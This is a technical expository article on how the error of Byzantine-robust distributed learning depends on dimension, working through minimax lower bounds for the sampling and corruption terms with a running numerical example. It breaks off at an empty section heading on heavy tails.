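# How the error of Byzantine-robust distributed learning depends on dimension, and whether the square-root-of-dimension term can be avoided

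## The estimation problem, its two sources of error, and the meaning of order-optimal

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies how to train a model on data spread across many machines when some of them may send false results. In each round, a central server sends the model's parameters to the machines, and each machine replies with a gradient, a vector that shows how the model's error on that machine's data changes with each parameter. The best-known setting is federated learning, where phones or hospitals keep their data and share only these vectors. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Computer scientists now use it for any component that may behave arbitrarily.

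How accurate the trained model can be depends on the number of machines m, the number of data points n on each, the number of parameters d, and the fraction α of machines that are Byzantine. The error is the sum of two terms. The *sampling term* comes from having finite data and would remain even if every machine were honest. It is of order √(d/(nm)), and no method can improve on that order in the worst case. The *corruption term* comes from the Byzantine machines and goes to zero as α does. Most of the disagreement in the field is about the corruption term, because under some popular ways of combining the machines' vectors it has an extra factor of √d, which is a thousand for a model with a million parameters.

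### The model and the threat

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, consider one server and m machines. Each machine holds n data points drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, so there are N = nm points in all. A loss function f(w; z) measures how badly the parameter vector w fits the data point z. The population loss F(w) is the average of f over the distribution, and the goal is to find the vector w* that minimises F. We cannot compute F directly because we have only the N points.

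An adversary controls αm of the machines. It knows all the data and the algorithm, can send any vector from any machine it controls, and can coordinate their messages. Su and Xu (2019), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, allow a stronger adversary that also sees the server's random bits and can take over a different set of machines in every round. In both cases α must be below one half, because a Byzantine majority could imitate honest machines whose data come from a population with a different w*.

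One round of robust gradient descent goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters wₜ to every machine.
2. Each honest machine computes the average gradient of the loss over its own n points, at wₜ, and sends back that vector of d numbers.
3. Each Byzantine machine sends whatever the adversary likes.
4. The server combines the m vectors into a single estimate g(wₜ) and takes a step, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ), where η is the step size. If the step leaves the allowed set of parameters, the server moves to the nearest point inside it.

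Robustness depends on the fourth step, where the server combines the vectors. The obvious method is to average them, but an adversary controlling a single Byzantine machine can then make the average equal any vector v by adding up the other m − 1 vectors to get S and sending mv − S. The server could probably detect a vector that extreme, but more moderate false vectors are harder to detect and, as Yin and colleagues point out, can still do a lot of damage. The server therefore needs *robust aggregation*, a rule whose output a minority of arbitrary vectors can change only by a bounded amount.

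Robustness alone is easy to achieve, though. As Yin and colleagues also remark, a server that ignores all messages and always outputs zero is immune to every attack. The interesting question is how much accuracy a robust server can keep.

### Mean estimation, the simplest case

Suppose the loss is f(w; z) = ½‖w − z‖², whose gradient is w − z. The population gradient is then w − μ, where μ is the mean of the distribution, so w* = μ and learning the parameter means estimating μ. (Yin and colleagues omit the ½, which only doubles the gradient.) An honest machine sends w minus the average of its n points. The server knows w, so it in effect receives m vectors, of which (1 − α)m are honest local averages and αm can be anything.

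Conversely, robust learning involves mean estimation, whatever the loss. An honest machine's gradient at a fixed w is an average of n independent random vectors whose mean is the true gradient ∇F(w), so in every round the server has to solve a robust mean estimation problem in d dimensions.

Now let every machine be honest and let the server take the plain average z̄ of all N points. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of a single data point. The error z̄ − μ is the sum of N independent deviations, divided by N. When one expands its squared length, the cross terms between different points average to zero, and each of the N remaining terms contributes E‖z − μ‖², which is the trace of Σ (the variances of all the coordinates added up). That leaves

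E‖z̄ − μ‖² = N · trace(Σ) / N² = trace(Σ) / N.

If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so that Σ = σ²I, the trace of Σ is dσ² and the mean squared error is σ²d/N. Its square root, σ√(d/N), is the sampling term.

The factor of √d comes from combining the errors in all d coordinates. Each coordinate of the average is off by about σ/√N. These errors are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras the length of the total error is about √d times the error in one coordinate, or σ√(d/N).

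For example, suppose m = 100 machines hold n = 1,000 points each, so N = 100,000. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 1, and let α = 0.1, so ten machines are Byzantine.

| Quantity in the running example | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full average in one coordinate | σ/√N | 0.003 |
| Error of the full average, all machines honest | σ√(d/N) | 0.32 |
| Error of the average over the 90 honest machines only | σ√(d/((1 − α)N)) | 0.33 |
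| Error of one honest machine's own average | σ√(d/n) | 3.2 |

The third row gives the error when the corrupted machines are known and their data is discarded. Losing ten machines' worth of data raises the error only from 0.32 to 0.33. The corruption term measures the additional error from not knowing which machines are corrupted. For Gaussian noise, this additional error must be at least of order ασ/√n, about 0.003 here. An extra factor of √d would raise it to 0.32, as large as the sampling term.

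The example also has far fewer points per machine than parameters, which Su and Xu argue is normal in practice. This is why the machines can't each solve the problem alone and send in their answers. With 1,000 points and 10,000 parameters, a single machine's answer has ten times the error of the pooled one.

### Spectral norm and trace

The trace is one of two common ways to measure the size of the noise. The other is the *spectral norm* of the covariance, which is the variance in the noisiest direction. For σ²I, the spectral norm is σ² and the trace is dσ². In general, the trace is between one and d times the spectral norm. It equals the spectral norm when all the noise lies along one direction, and d times the spectral norm when the noise is equal in every direction.

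Both matter even when every machine is honest. Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson, in their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), separate their roles: the trace sets the typical size of the average's error, and the spectral norm controls how much that error fluctuates from one dataset to the next. For Gaussian data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖z̄ − μ‖ ≤ √(trace(Σ)/N) + √(2 ‖Σ‖ log(1/δ)/N),

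where ‖Σ‖ is the spectral norm. In the running example the first part is 0.316. With δ set to one in a thousand, the second part is only 0.012. So the sampling error is about 0.32 practically every time, and there is no hoping for a lucky draw. The formula trace(Σ)/N for the mean squared error holds for any distribution with a covariance matrix, but this sharper bound does not. As *On the estimation of the mean of a random vector* (2016) cautions, the plain average of heavy-tailed data can stray much further than Gaussian data would suggest.

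The adversary can also exploit the gap between the two measures. An honest machine's average lies about 3.2 from μ, but in any one fixed direction it typically deviates by only σ/√n, about 0.03. A Byzantine machine can send a vector displaced from μ by 3.2 along one chosen direction. Its distance from μ is then ordinary, but its displacement along that direction is a hundred standard deviations. A rule that uses only distances can't tell this vector from an honest one. Checking along the chosen direction would expose it, but the server doesn't know that direction in advance.

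Much of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from this choice of measure. Yin and colleagues analyze the median assuming that the trace of the gradient's covariance is at most V². Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, assume instead that its spectral norm is at most σ². For noise with covariance σ²I, V = σ√d, so an error of V√(d/N) is √d times as large as an error of σ√(d/N), even though the two expressions look alike. In the running example V is 100, and the first expression is 32 while the second is 0.32. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about two papers by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who also assume a bounded trace.

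Yin and colleagues are open about V growing with the dimension. They work out a linear regression in which each feature is +1 or −1 at random and the response has noise of variance σ². The trace of the gradient's covariance at w comes to

(d − 1)‖w − w*‖² + dσ²,

so V grows like √d even when w is right at the optimum. The spectral norm behaves quite differently in the same example. Working out the full covariance matrix shows that the variance in any single direction is at most 2‖w − w*‖² + σ², however large d is. This is an ordinary regression problem, nothing contrived, and a bound stated in terms of V quietly contains a factor of √d that a bound in terms of σ would have to show.

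The sampling error can also be small when d is large. If the variances in the different directions fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the trace never exceeds 1.65, so with 10,000 parameters and N = 100,000 the sampling error is 0.004 instead of 0.32. The d in √(d/N) is a stand-in for the trace, and it is accurate only when the noise is spread fairly evenly across directions.

### From gradient error to parameter error

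Aggregation gives the server an estimate of the gradient, but the goal is to find the parameter w*. Suppose the estimate g(w) is always within distance Δ of the true gradient ∇F(w). How far from w* does gradient descent end up?

The cleanest answer needs two properties of F. It is *λ-strongly convex* if it curves upwards at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature λ, that is, if

F(w′) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), w′ − w⟩ + (λ/2)‖w′ − w‖²

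for all w and w′. It is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Only the population loss has to be strongly convex; the loss on an individual data point need not be.

Take the step size η = 1/L. Moving back into the allowed set never increases the distance to w*, so that part can be ignored. The triangle inequality then splits each step into the step an exact gradient would have produced, plus an error of at most Δ/L. An exact step multiplies the distance to w* by at most 1 − λ/(L + λ), which gives

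‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ)) ‖wₜ − w*‖ + Δ/L.

Over T rounds the starting distance decays geometrically. The errors form a geometric series whose sum is at most (Δ/L) · (L + λ)/λ, and since λ ≤ L this is no more than 2Δ/λ. So

‖w_T − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 2Δ/λ.

The first part shrinks quickly. With λ = 1, L = 10, a start at distance 10 from w* and Δ = 0.32, it drops below the second part after 29 rounds. More rounds then hardly help, and the error depends mainly on the accuracy of the aggregation. Zhu and colleagues use the same inequality as Yin and colleagues, so their theorems for strongly convex losses differ only in Δ. For mean estimation, where λ = L = 1, the inequality gives an error bound of 2Δ, which is loose because a single step of size 1 from any starting point leaves an error of at most Δ.

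Because of the division by λ, a very flat loss turns a small gradient error into a large parameter error. Su and Xu note that both λ and L may themselves change with d, in which case the error has dimension dependence that isn't in Δ. When F is not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues still get guarantees in terms of Δ, but weaker ones. For convex losses, they bound the excess loss by roughly 16‖w₀ − w*‖Δ. For non-convex losses, they show that the true gradient has length at most √2 Δ at some round.

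The "always" above is harder to guarantee after the first step. At a starting point w₀ fixed in advance, the honest gradients are independent of each other, so the mean estimation analysis applies directly. But w₁ depends on the data, and the machines reuse the same data to compute gradients at w₁, so, as Su and Xu stress, the honest gradients are no longer independent given w₁. The usual remedy is to prove *uniform convergence*, a guarantee that g(w) is within Δ of ∇F(w) at every w at once, including whichever w the algorithm visits. This is a stronger requirement than accuracy at one point, and proofs of it can introduce additional factors of d. Other analyses avoid the difficulty by assuming that the machines draw fresh data in every round.

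### Minimax rates and what "order-optimal" means

The standard definition of the best possible error is the minimax error, which *Minimax Theory* (Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman, 2010) describes as the minimum worst-case behaviour of a procedure. For a given class of distributions, an estimator's worst case is its largest expected error over the distributions in the class. The minimax error is the smallest worst case over all estimators. With Byzantine machines, the worst case also covers everything the adversary might send.

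The exact minimax error is usually too hard to find, so people look for the *minimax rate* instead. In their lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), Philippe Rigollet and Jan-Christian Hütter call φ the minimax rate if some estimator has worst-case squared error at most a constant times φ and no estimator has worst-case squared error below another constant times φ. Constant factors don't affect the rate, so they write σ²d/n rather than 7σ²d/n (their n is the total number of points, N here). In the running example, multiplying the squared error by 7 would raise the error from 0.32 to 0.84 without changing the rate.

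A minimax rate also depends on the class of distributions considered, since enlarging the class cannot reduce the worst-case error. Without Byzantine machines, Su and Xu give √(d/N) as the minimax rate for a general d-dimensional parameter, and they add that a better rate may be possible with extra structure, such as most entries of the parameter being zero. With Byzantine machines, the corruption term scales with α for Gaussian noise but with √α if only bounded covariance is assumed. Different "optimal" rates in two papers can therefore both be correct.

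An algorithm is *order-optimal* if its guarantee matches the minimax rate up to constant factors, but papers differ in which parameters the match has to cover.

Yin and colleagues use "order-optimal" to mean optimal in α, n and m, with d held fixed. They write their target rate as α/√n + 1/√(nm), omitting every factor that doesn't involve α, n or m, and they say that the dependence on d in their theorems may not be optimal. Without the omitted factors, the formula gives 0.006 for the running example, about fifty times smaller than the sampling error that would remain even if every machine were honest. Su and Xu describe the result as order-optimal when d is a constant, but call its dependence on d "highly suboptimal".

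Zhu and colleagues want a rate that is near-optimal in all four parameters, including d. This stricter sense is the relevant one for whether the extra √d can be avoided, because under the first definition an algorithm could be worse than optimal by a factor of √d, or of d, and still count as order-optimal.

The "near" in that phrase means optimal up to logarithms, a third usage. Zhu and colleagues' best bound for an efficient algorithm has d · log(1 + nmDL) where the lower bound has d, with D the diameter of the parameter set and L the smoothness constant. The logarithmic factor is negligible next to a factor of √d = 100, and theorists tend to treat it that way, but with D = L = 1 it is about 11.5, which raises the sampling part of the bound from 0.32 to 1.07. The factor arises because the guarantee must hold at every w at once, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether it can be removed.

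## Proofs that the sampling term cannot be removed

When every machine is honest and all N points are on one computer, averaging the points gives a mean squared error of σ²d/N. No other method has a lower worst-case error, however much computation it uses. The worst-case root-mean-square error of robust distributed learning is therefore also at least σ√(d/N), because the server has less information.

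The two standard proofs both assume N independent points from N(μ, σ²I), with σ known and μ unknown. The first puts a Gaussian prior on μ and gives the exact lower bound. The second packs a huge number of candidate means into a small ball. Its bound is weaker by a constant factor, but it also applies to bounded parameter sets and shows that the error is large with substantial probability, not just on average.

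Any such proof has to consider many means at once, because for any single mean μ, an estimator that ignores the data and always outputs μ has zero error (Wu, 2020, *Information-theoretic methods for high-dimensional statistics*). The solution is to draw μ at random from some distribution, the *prior*, and find the smallest average error that any method can have, the *Bayes risk*. A method's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error, so the Bayes risk is a lower bound on the minimax error, whatever the prior. According to Wu, essentially all lower-bound techniques consist of this inequality and a well-chosen prior.

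### A Gaussian prior gives the exact floor

We draw μ from N(0, τ²I). The coordinates of μ are independent, and so is the noise in them. Observations of one coordinate therefore don't help us estimate another, and we can treat each coordinate separately.

Write μⱼ for the j-th coordinate of μ and zᵢⱼ for that of the i-th data point. By Bayes' rule, the density of μⱼ given the data (the posterior) is proportional to

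exp(−μⱼ²/(2τ²)) · exp(−Σᵢ(zᵢⱼ − μⱼ)²/(2σ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in μⱼ, so the posterior is Gaussian. The coefficient of μⱼ² is −½(1/τ² + N/σ²), which gives a posterior variance of

v = 1/(1/τ² + N/σ²) = τ²σ²/(σ² + Nτ²).

The posterior mean is Nτ²/(σ² + Nτ²) times the average of the observations in that coordinate, so it is slightly closer to zero than that average.

Now suppose some method guesses a for μⱼ. Given the data, its expected squared error is v plus the squared distance from a to the posterior mean. It cannot be less than v, and v is the same for every dataset. Randomising the guess doesn't help, since the bound holds for each outcome of the random bits. Adding up the d coordinates gives

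Bayes risk = d · τ²σ²/(σ² + Nτ²) = (σ²d/N) · 1/(1 + σ²/(Nτ²)).

Every method's worst-case error is at least this large for every τ. As τ grows, the last factor tends to 1, so the bound tends to σ²d/N. The plain average has this mean squared error at every μ, so the minimax squared error is exactly σ²d/N.

The prior does not have to be very wide for the Bayes risk to come close to its limit. In the running example (d = 10,000, N = 100,000, σ = 1), a prior with τ = 0.01 puts μ at a distance of about 1 from the origin. The Bayes risk is then 0.091, against a limit of 0.1. Taking square roots to get distances gives 0.30 and 0.32, so knowing roughly how far μ is from the origin reduces the error by only about 5%.

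The James–Stein estimator, which Wu gives as an example, also reaches the floor. It multiplies the average z̄ by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/(N‖z̄‖²). For d ≥ 3 its expected squared error is smaller than the average's at every μ. In the running example, its typical error is about 0.004 when μ is zero, compared with 0.32 for the average. When μ is at distance 1 from the origin, its error is 0.30, and its advantage shrinks toward zero as μ moves further out. The two estimators therefore have the same worst-case error. The floor applies only to that worst case, so a method can still do much better at some values of μ.

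The same lower bound holds for the class of all distributions whose covariance has spectral norm at most σ². This class contains N(μ, σ²I), so its minimax error cannot be lower than in the Gaussian case. The trace of the covariance is at most dσ² throughout the class, so the average still has a mean squared error of at most σ²d/N. With honest data, allowing heavy tails therefore does not change the minimax mean squared error.

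### The packing proof

A lower bound on the mean squared error can hold even if the error is almost always small. For example, the mean squared error is 0.1 if the error is 10 on one dataset in a thousand and zero on the rest. To rule this out, a proof has to show that the error is large with a probability that doesn't shrink as d and N grow.

The usual tool is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe as the oldest information-theoretic tool for such impossibility results and arguably still the most versatile. Suppose someone picks one of M candidates uniformly at random and generates data from it. Let I be the mutual information between the choice and the data, which measures how much the data reduce the uncertainty about the choice. Then any rule for guessing the candidate from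 the data is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log M,

with natural logarithms throughout. The proof for the sampling term follows Wu, with explicit constants:

1. **Pack candidates into a ball.** Take the ball of radius r around the origin. Add points one at a time, each more than r/4 from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the ball is then within r/4 of a candidate, so small balls of radius r/4 around the candidates cover the large ball. A small ball has (1/4)^d of the large ball's volume, so there must be at least 4^d candidates, and log M is at least 1.39d.
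2. **Bound the information.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easy it is to tell data from one distribution apart from data from another. For N points from N(u, σ²I) against N points from N(0, σ²I) it equals N‖u‖²/(2σ²). The mutual information is at most the largest divergence of any candidate from a common reference distribution. Taking N(0, σ²I) as the reference gives I ≤ Nr²/(2σ²).
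3. **Choose the radius.** Set r = σ√(d/N). Then I is at most d/2, while log M is at least 1.39d. By Fano's inequality, any guess is wrong with probability at least 1 − (d/2 + 0.69)/(1.39d), which is about 0.64 when d is large.
4. **Turn estimates into guesses.** Given an estimate of μ, guess the nearest candidate. If the estimate is within r/8 of the true candidate, the guess is right, because every other candidate is more than r/4 from the true one. A wrong guess therefore implies an error of at least r/8.

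So for every method there is a μ at which the error is at least σ√(d/N)/8 with probability about 0.64 or more. In the running example, the ball has radius 0.32 and contains more than 10^6020 candidates, and this lower bound on the error is 0.04.

A larger radius r spreads the candidates further apart, so a wrong guess produces a larger error. But the information grows like r², and once r exceeds about 1.7σ√(d/N) it could be enough to identify the candidate, so the inequality no longer gives a useful bound. The final answer contains a factor of √d because the logarithm of the number of candidates, log M, grows in proportion to d, so r² can too.

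Step 2 has several variants. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, bounds the information by the average divergence between pairs of candidates, so the argument needs no reference distribution. For this packing the average is at most d, twice the bound above, which lowers the guaranteed probability of a wrong guess from 0.64 to 0.28. The rate is the same because this probability is still a constant. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to directly bound the probability that an estimate misses by more than a given distance. Its continuous version replaces the number of candidates with a ratio of volumes.

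The packing proof also works when the parameter lies in a set of finite diameter D, as both Yin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues assume. The Gaussian prior doesn't cover this case because it always puts some probability outside such a set. The packing needs only a ball of radius σ√(d/N) inside the set. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, if the whole set were smaller than the floor, a method could ignore the data, answer with a point in the middle, and have an error below the floor.

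For Gaussian data with unrestricted μ, Wu proves a sharper bound on the probability of a large error. The proof uses Anderson's lemma, which implies that a ball of fixed radius captures the most probability under a Gaussian distribution when both have the same centre. The posterior mean therefore maximises the chance of being within distance t of μ, just as it minimises the expected squared error. Letting τ grow as before shows that the worst-case probability of missing by more than t is at least P(σ‖Z‖/√N > t), where Z is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. In high dimensions ‖Z‖ is almost always close to √d. For any method in the running example, there is a μ at which the error exceeds 0.31 with a probability of more than 99%. The packing proof gives a much weaker bound, an error of 0.04 with probability 0.64.

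The crudeness comes from reducing the problem to a finite list of candidates, and an information argument can avoid it. The lecture notes *Classical asymptotics in statistics* do so by keeping the Gaussian prior. Estimating μ with mean squared error D requires at least (d/2)log(τ²d/D) of information, and the data provide (d/2)log(1 + Nτ²/σ²). The first cannot exceed the second, so D ≥ dτ²/(1 + Nτ²/σ²). This is the same Bayes risk as before, and it again tends to σ²d/N.

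### Why two candidates miss the dimension

It would be simpler to compare just two means. This is Le Cam's two-point method, and for many one-dimensional problems it gives the right rate. Suppose μ is equally likely to be μ₀ or μ₁, a distance s apart. If s is small, the data cannot reliably distinguish them, and any estimate must be far from at least one of them. For squared error Wu derives the bound

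minimax squared error ≥ (s²/4)(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a single dataset always settles which one is correct.

For Gaussian data, TV depends only on s√N/σ. The best choice is s ≈ 2.4σ/√N, which gives a bound of about 0.33σ²/N. This bound does not depend on d, and no other choice of μ₀ and μ₁ would change that, because the axes can always be rotated so that μ₀ and μ₁ differ only in the first coordinate. The other d − 1 coordinates of the mean are then the same for both candidates, so a method given the two candidates has those coordinates exactly and faces only a one-dimensional problem.

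To recover the factor of d, the prior has to leave all d directions uncertain at once. The simplest such prior places μ at one of the 2^d corners of a cube. Each coordinate of μ is independently 0 or 2.4σ/√N, so the two-point bound applies to each coordinate separately and the d bounds add up. This construction is called Assouad's lemma, and for Gaussian data it gives a stronger bound than the packing.

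| Prior on μ | Floor on the mean squared error | Square root of the floor in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Two means, 2.4σ/√N apart | 0.33σ²/N | 0.0018 |
| At least 4^d means packed into a ball | 0.01σ²d/N | 0.03 |
| 2^d corners of a cube with side 2.4σ/√N | 0.33σ²d/N | 0.18 |
| Gaussian, as τ grows | σ²d/N | 0.32 |

All four bounds are correct, but the first is too weak by a factor of about 170 in distance, so a two-candidate bound that does not depend on d is not evidence that the true error does not. The same caution applies to the corruption term, because Yin and colleagues prove their lower bound of order ασ/√n by comparing two means.

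### From honest data to robust learning

Nothing so far involves Byzantine machines, a server or a general loss function. Carrying the floor over takes three short arguments.

A Byzantine machine may send anything, including exactly what an honest machine would have sent, so a robust method's worst-case error is at least its error when all m machines are honest. The adversary can raise this lower bound slightly, also without deception, by having its machines send zeros in every round. Then only (1 − α)N points influence what the server receives, and the bound becomes σ√(d/((1 − α)N)), the error of an average over the honest machines alone. Since α is below one half, this is less than 1.42 times the original bound.

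The lower bound also holds in distributed learning, where the server sees gradients instead of the data. A computer holding all N points could simulate the server and every honest machine, and so reproduce the result of any distributed protocol. If a protocol had an error below the bound, this computer could achieve the same error, which the proofs above rule out.

Mean estimation is a strongly convex learning problem, so any guarantee for all strongly convex, smooth losses must cover it. The stronger assumptions in some theorems don't remove the sampling term, because Gaussian gradient noise has bounded skewness and light tails and so satisfies them.

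Changing the loss slightly also shows that the division by λ in the earlier convergence bound is unavoidable. With the loss f(w; z) = (λ/2)‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩, the gradient is λw − z, so the gradient noise still has covariance σ²I, but the minimiser is now w* = μ/λ. Estimating w* means estimating μ and dividing by λ, so the floor becomes σ√(d/N)/λ. With λ = 0.1, the floor in the running example is 3.2.

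This reduction shows that some strongly convex problems, but not necessarily all, are as hard as mean estimation. The error can be smaller when the loss has less noise in its gradients or more curvature.

Yin and colleagues state in their Observation 1 that, for Gaussian data, any algorithm has a constant probability of an error of order α/√n + √(d/(nm)), with σ treated as a constant. They prove the α/√n term in an appendix. For the √(d/(nm)) term, they only cite "standard results from minimax theory" and an earlier version of Wu's notes. Su and Xu cite the same notes for their minimax rate of √(d/N), which they state for the "failure-free and centralized setting". They point specifically to the proof with the Gaussian prior, which concerns the mean squared error. The constant-probability version in Observation 1 needs either the packing argument or Anderson's lemma, both of which are in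 the 2020 version of Wu's notes. Roch and Bharti (2021), in *High-dimensional probability and statistics*, also present the lower bound for Gaussian means as textbook material, and note that the maximum likelihood estimator, here the plain average, attains it.

### Why more communication does not help

A server cannot beat the lower bound by querying the machines many times, because the simulation argument holds for any number of rounds. Yin and colleagues accordingly say that their bound holds regardless of communication costs. For mean estimation, we can see directly why extra rounds do not help.

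Zhu and colleagues use this in their own lower bound. An honest machine's first reply reveals its local average z̄ᵢ. When the server asks for the gradient at new parameters w′, the reply combines w′ with the same z̄ᵢ, so the server could have calculated it itself. The same is true of protocols in which each machine takes several gradient steps before replying, because those steps also depend on the data only through z̄ᵢ.

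A protocol with a thousand rounds is therefore equivalent to one in which each honest machine sends its local average once. Zhu and colleagues then consider an adversary that controls a fixed set of machines and has each of them send the same false average in every round. This reduces the problem to a single robust mean estimation with m vectors, where the term σ√(d/(mn)) appears. Their theorem holds for any number of rounds and unlimited computing power. Like Yin and colleagues, they take this term from earlier work on robust estimation.

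For other losses gradient descent often needs many rounds, but these rounds only reduce the error that comes from the starting point. The floor would fall if the machines drew new data. With n fresh points per machine in each round, T rounds would use TN points and the floor would be σ√(d/(TN)). In the running example, 29 rounds would lower it from 0.32 to 0.06. Results that assume fresh data in every round are therefore not directly comparable with results for a fixed dataset.

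### The conditions behind the d

Because of this floor, guaranteeing a mean squared error of ε² requires N ≥ σ²d/ε² data points. In the running example, reducing the error from 0.32 to 0.1 takes a million points instead of 100,000. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the requirement, but Wu warns against treating this linear growth as a general law, because it depends on the quantity being estimated and the error measure.

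The proofs measure error as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true parameters. If only the largest error in any single coordinate matters, the plain average is off by about 0.013 in the running example, and the minimax rate is √(log d/N). The proofs also allow μ to point in any direction. The cube, the packing and the Gaussian prior all rely on this, and none would be valid if most entries of μ were known in advance to be zero.

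The last condition, that the noise has variance σ² in every coordinate, is easy to relax. If coordinate j has a known variance σⱼ², the calculation with the Gaussian prior still works with σⱼ² in place of σ², and the contribution of each coordinate approaches σⱼ²/N as τ grows. The exact lower bound on the mean squared error is then trace(Σ)/N, which the plain average attains.

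## Proofs of how much error Byzantine machines must add

Byzantine machines impose a second lower bound on the error, in addition to the one from sampling, because they can make data from one distribution look like data from another. If two different means lead to exactly the same messages, the server cannot tell which is the true one, however much computation or communication it uses. How far apart two such means can be depends on what we assume about the honest data, but the error the adversary can force in the two cases below does not depend on the dimension d. It is of order ασ/√n for Gaussian data, and of the larger order σ√(α/n) if we assume only that the covariance is bounded.

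### Two Gaussian means that no server can tell apart

Yin and colleagues prove the Gaussian bound in an appendix, using an argument already known in robust statistics. Suppose a data point comes from either N(μ₁, σ²I) or N(μ₂, σ²I), and let p₁ and p₂ be the corresponding densities of one honest machine's dataset of n points. For any α below one half, the two means can be chosen so that the total variation distance between p₁ and p₂ is α/(1 − α), because the distance rises continuously from 0 towards 1 as the means move apart.

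Let each machine be Byzantine with probability α, independently of the others. A Byzantine machine draws a false dataset, from the density q₁ if the true mean is μ₁ and from q₂ if it is μ₂, where

q₁ = ((1 − α)/α) · max(p₂ − p₁, 0) and q₂ = ((1 − α)/α) · max(p₁ − p₂, 0).

Both are proper densities. The total variation distance is the integral of max(p₂ − p₁, 0), which we set to α/(1 − α), so q₁ integrates to one, and by symmetry so does q₂. The dataset of a randomly chosen machine then has the density

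(1 − α)p₁ + αq₁ = (1 − α) · max(p₁, p₂) = (1 − α)p₂ + αq₂.

The Byzantine machines supply the datasets that would have been more common under the other mean. The server's estimate therefore has the same distribution whichever mean is true. No estimate can be less than half the gap from both μ₁ and μ₂, so for at least one of them the server's error is at least half the gap with probability at least one half. Adding machines does not reduce this error, because the two cases look identical however many machines there are.

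It remains to work out the gap. For two Gaussian datasets of n points, the total variation distance is at most √n‖μ₁ − μ₂‖/(2σ). Since it equals α/(1 − α), we get

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ ≥ 2ασ/((1 − α)√n) ≥ 2ασ/√n,

and the forced error, half of this, is at least ασ/√n. In the running example (d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000, α = 0.1, σ = 1) that is 0.0032.

The exact value, half the gap, is slightly higher. It equals x · σ/√n, where x is the point at which the standard normal distribution function reaches 1/(2(1 − α)). For small α, x is about 1.25α, and in the running example the forced error is 0.0044. As α approaches one half, x goes to infinity. In one dimension, the median's worst-case error approaches this lower bound as m grows, because the worst an adversary can do is send αm enormous values, which shifts the median by x · σ/√n.

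The attack is very mild. In the running example, a Byzantine machine's false average typically lies 0.044 from the true mean, in the direction of the other mean. This is 1.4 times the standard deviation of an honest local average. In every other direction, the false average has the same distribution as an honest one. The Byzantine machines don't need to see anyone else's data or coordinate with each other. Once they have drawn their false datasets, they can follow the protocol exactly and compute every gradient correctly from those datasets. The bound therefore holds for any number of rounds and any kind of message, even if the server collects all the raw data.

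The attack is also designed for the best possible server rather than a naive one. Apart from sampling noise, the plain average lands halfway between μ₁ and μ₂, and no method can do better here, though the plain average fails against cruder attacks.

### A random or a fixed number of Byzantine machines

Yin and colleagues' model has exactly αm Byzantine machines, but their proof lets the number vary. In the running example, the number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. It exceeds 10 about 42% of the time, so strictly speaking the proof gives the adversary more machines than the model allows.

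We can fix this by running the same argument with α/2 in place of α. In the running example, the number of Byzantine machines then averages 5 and exceeds 10 only about 1% of the time. Even if we ignore those cases, for one of the two means the server still has a probability of at least 0.48 of missing by at least half the gap, which is now smaller. The forced error falls by a factor of about two, from 0.0044 to 0.0021, but the rate doesn't change.

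*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) proves a general version of this repair. In our notation, a lower bound on the expected error under random corruption at rate α/2 also holds when at most αm machines are corrupted, after subtracting a correction of at most e^(−αm/6) times the diameter of the parameter set. This correction is negligible with 1,000 Byzantine machines, but with 10 the factor e^(−αm/6) is 0.19, so the general bound is crude and the direct calculation above is better.

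In the random model, at least half the machines can also turn out to be Byzantine by chance. The probability of this is about 6 in 10²⁴ in the running example, but Bateni and Dalalyan show that this possibility alone makes every estimator's worst-case expected error infinite if the parameter can be arbitrarily large. This is one reason to state results in terms of an error that occurs with constant probability, as both Yin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do. The problem doesn't arise when the number of Byzantine machines is fixed at less than half the total.

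The lower bound also applies to an adversary who chooses which machines to corrupt after seeing all the data, because that adversary is stronger than the one in this proof. According to Bateni and Dalalyan, earlier work had shown that, for estimating Gaussian means, this extra power raises the minimax rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Is the missing d real?

As with the sampling term, comparing two means cannot show that the true error is independent of d. Showing that requires an estimator whose error stays as small as the lower bound as d grows.

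Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, provide one. They analyse Tukey's median, the point that lies as deep as possible in the data when one looks along every direction and not just along the coordinate axes. For m vectors from a Gaussian with identity covariance, a fraction α of them corrupted, they bound its squared error by a constant times the larger of d/m and α². Honest local averages have covariance σ²I/n, so rescaling gives an error of order

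max(σ√(d/(nm)), ασ/√n).

They also prove a matching lower bound, so for Gaussian mean estimation with random corruption, the corruption term does not depend on d, and an extra √d is a defect of the aggregator.

Their theorem needs α below one fifth and m larger than some constant times d, so it does not cover the running example, which has a hundred times more parameters than machines. Tukey's median is also very slow to compute in high dimensions, so this result leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can do as well.

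### Heavy tails raise the floor to σ√(α/n)

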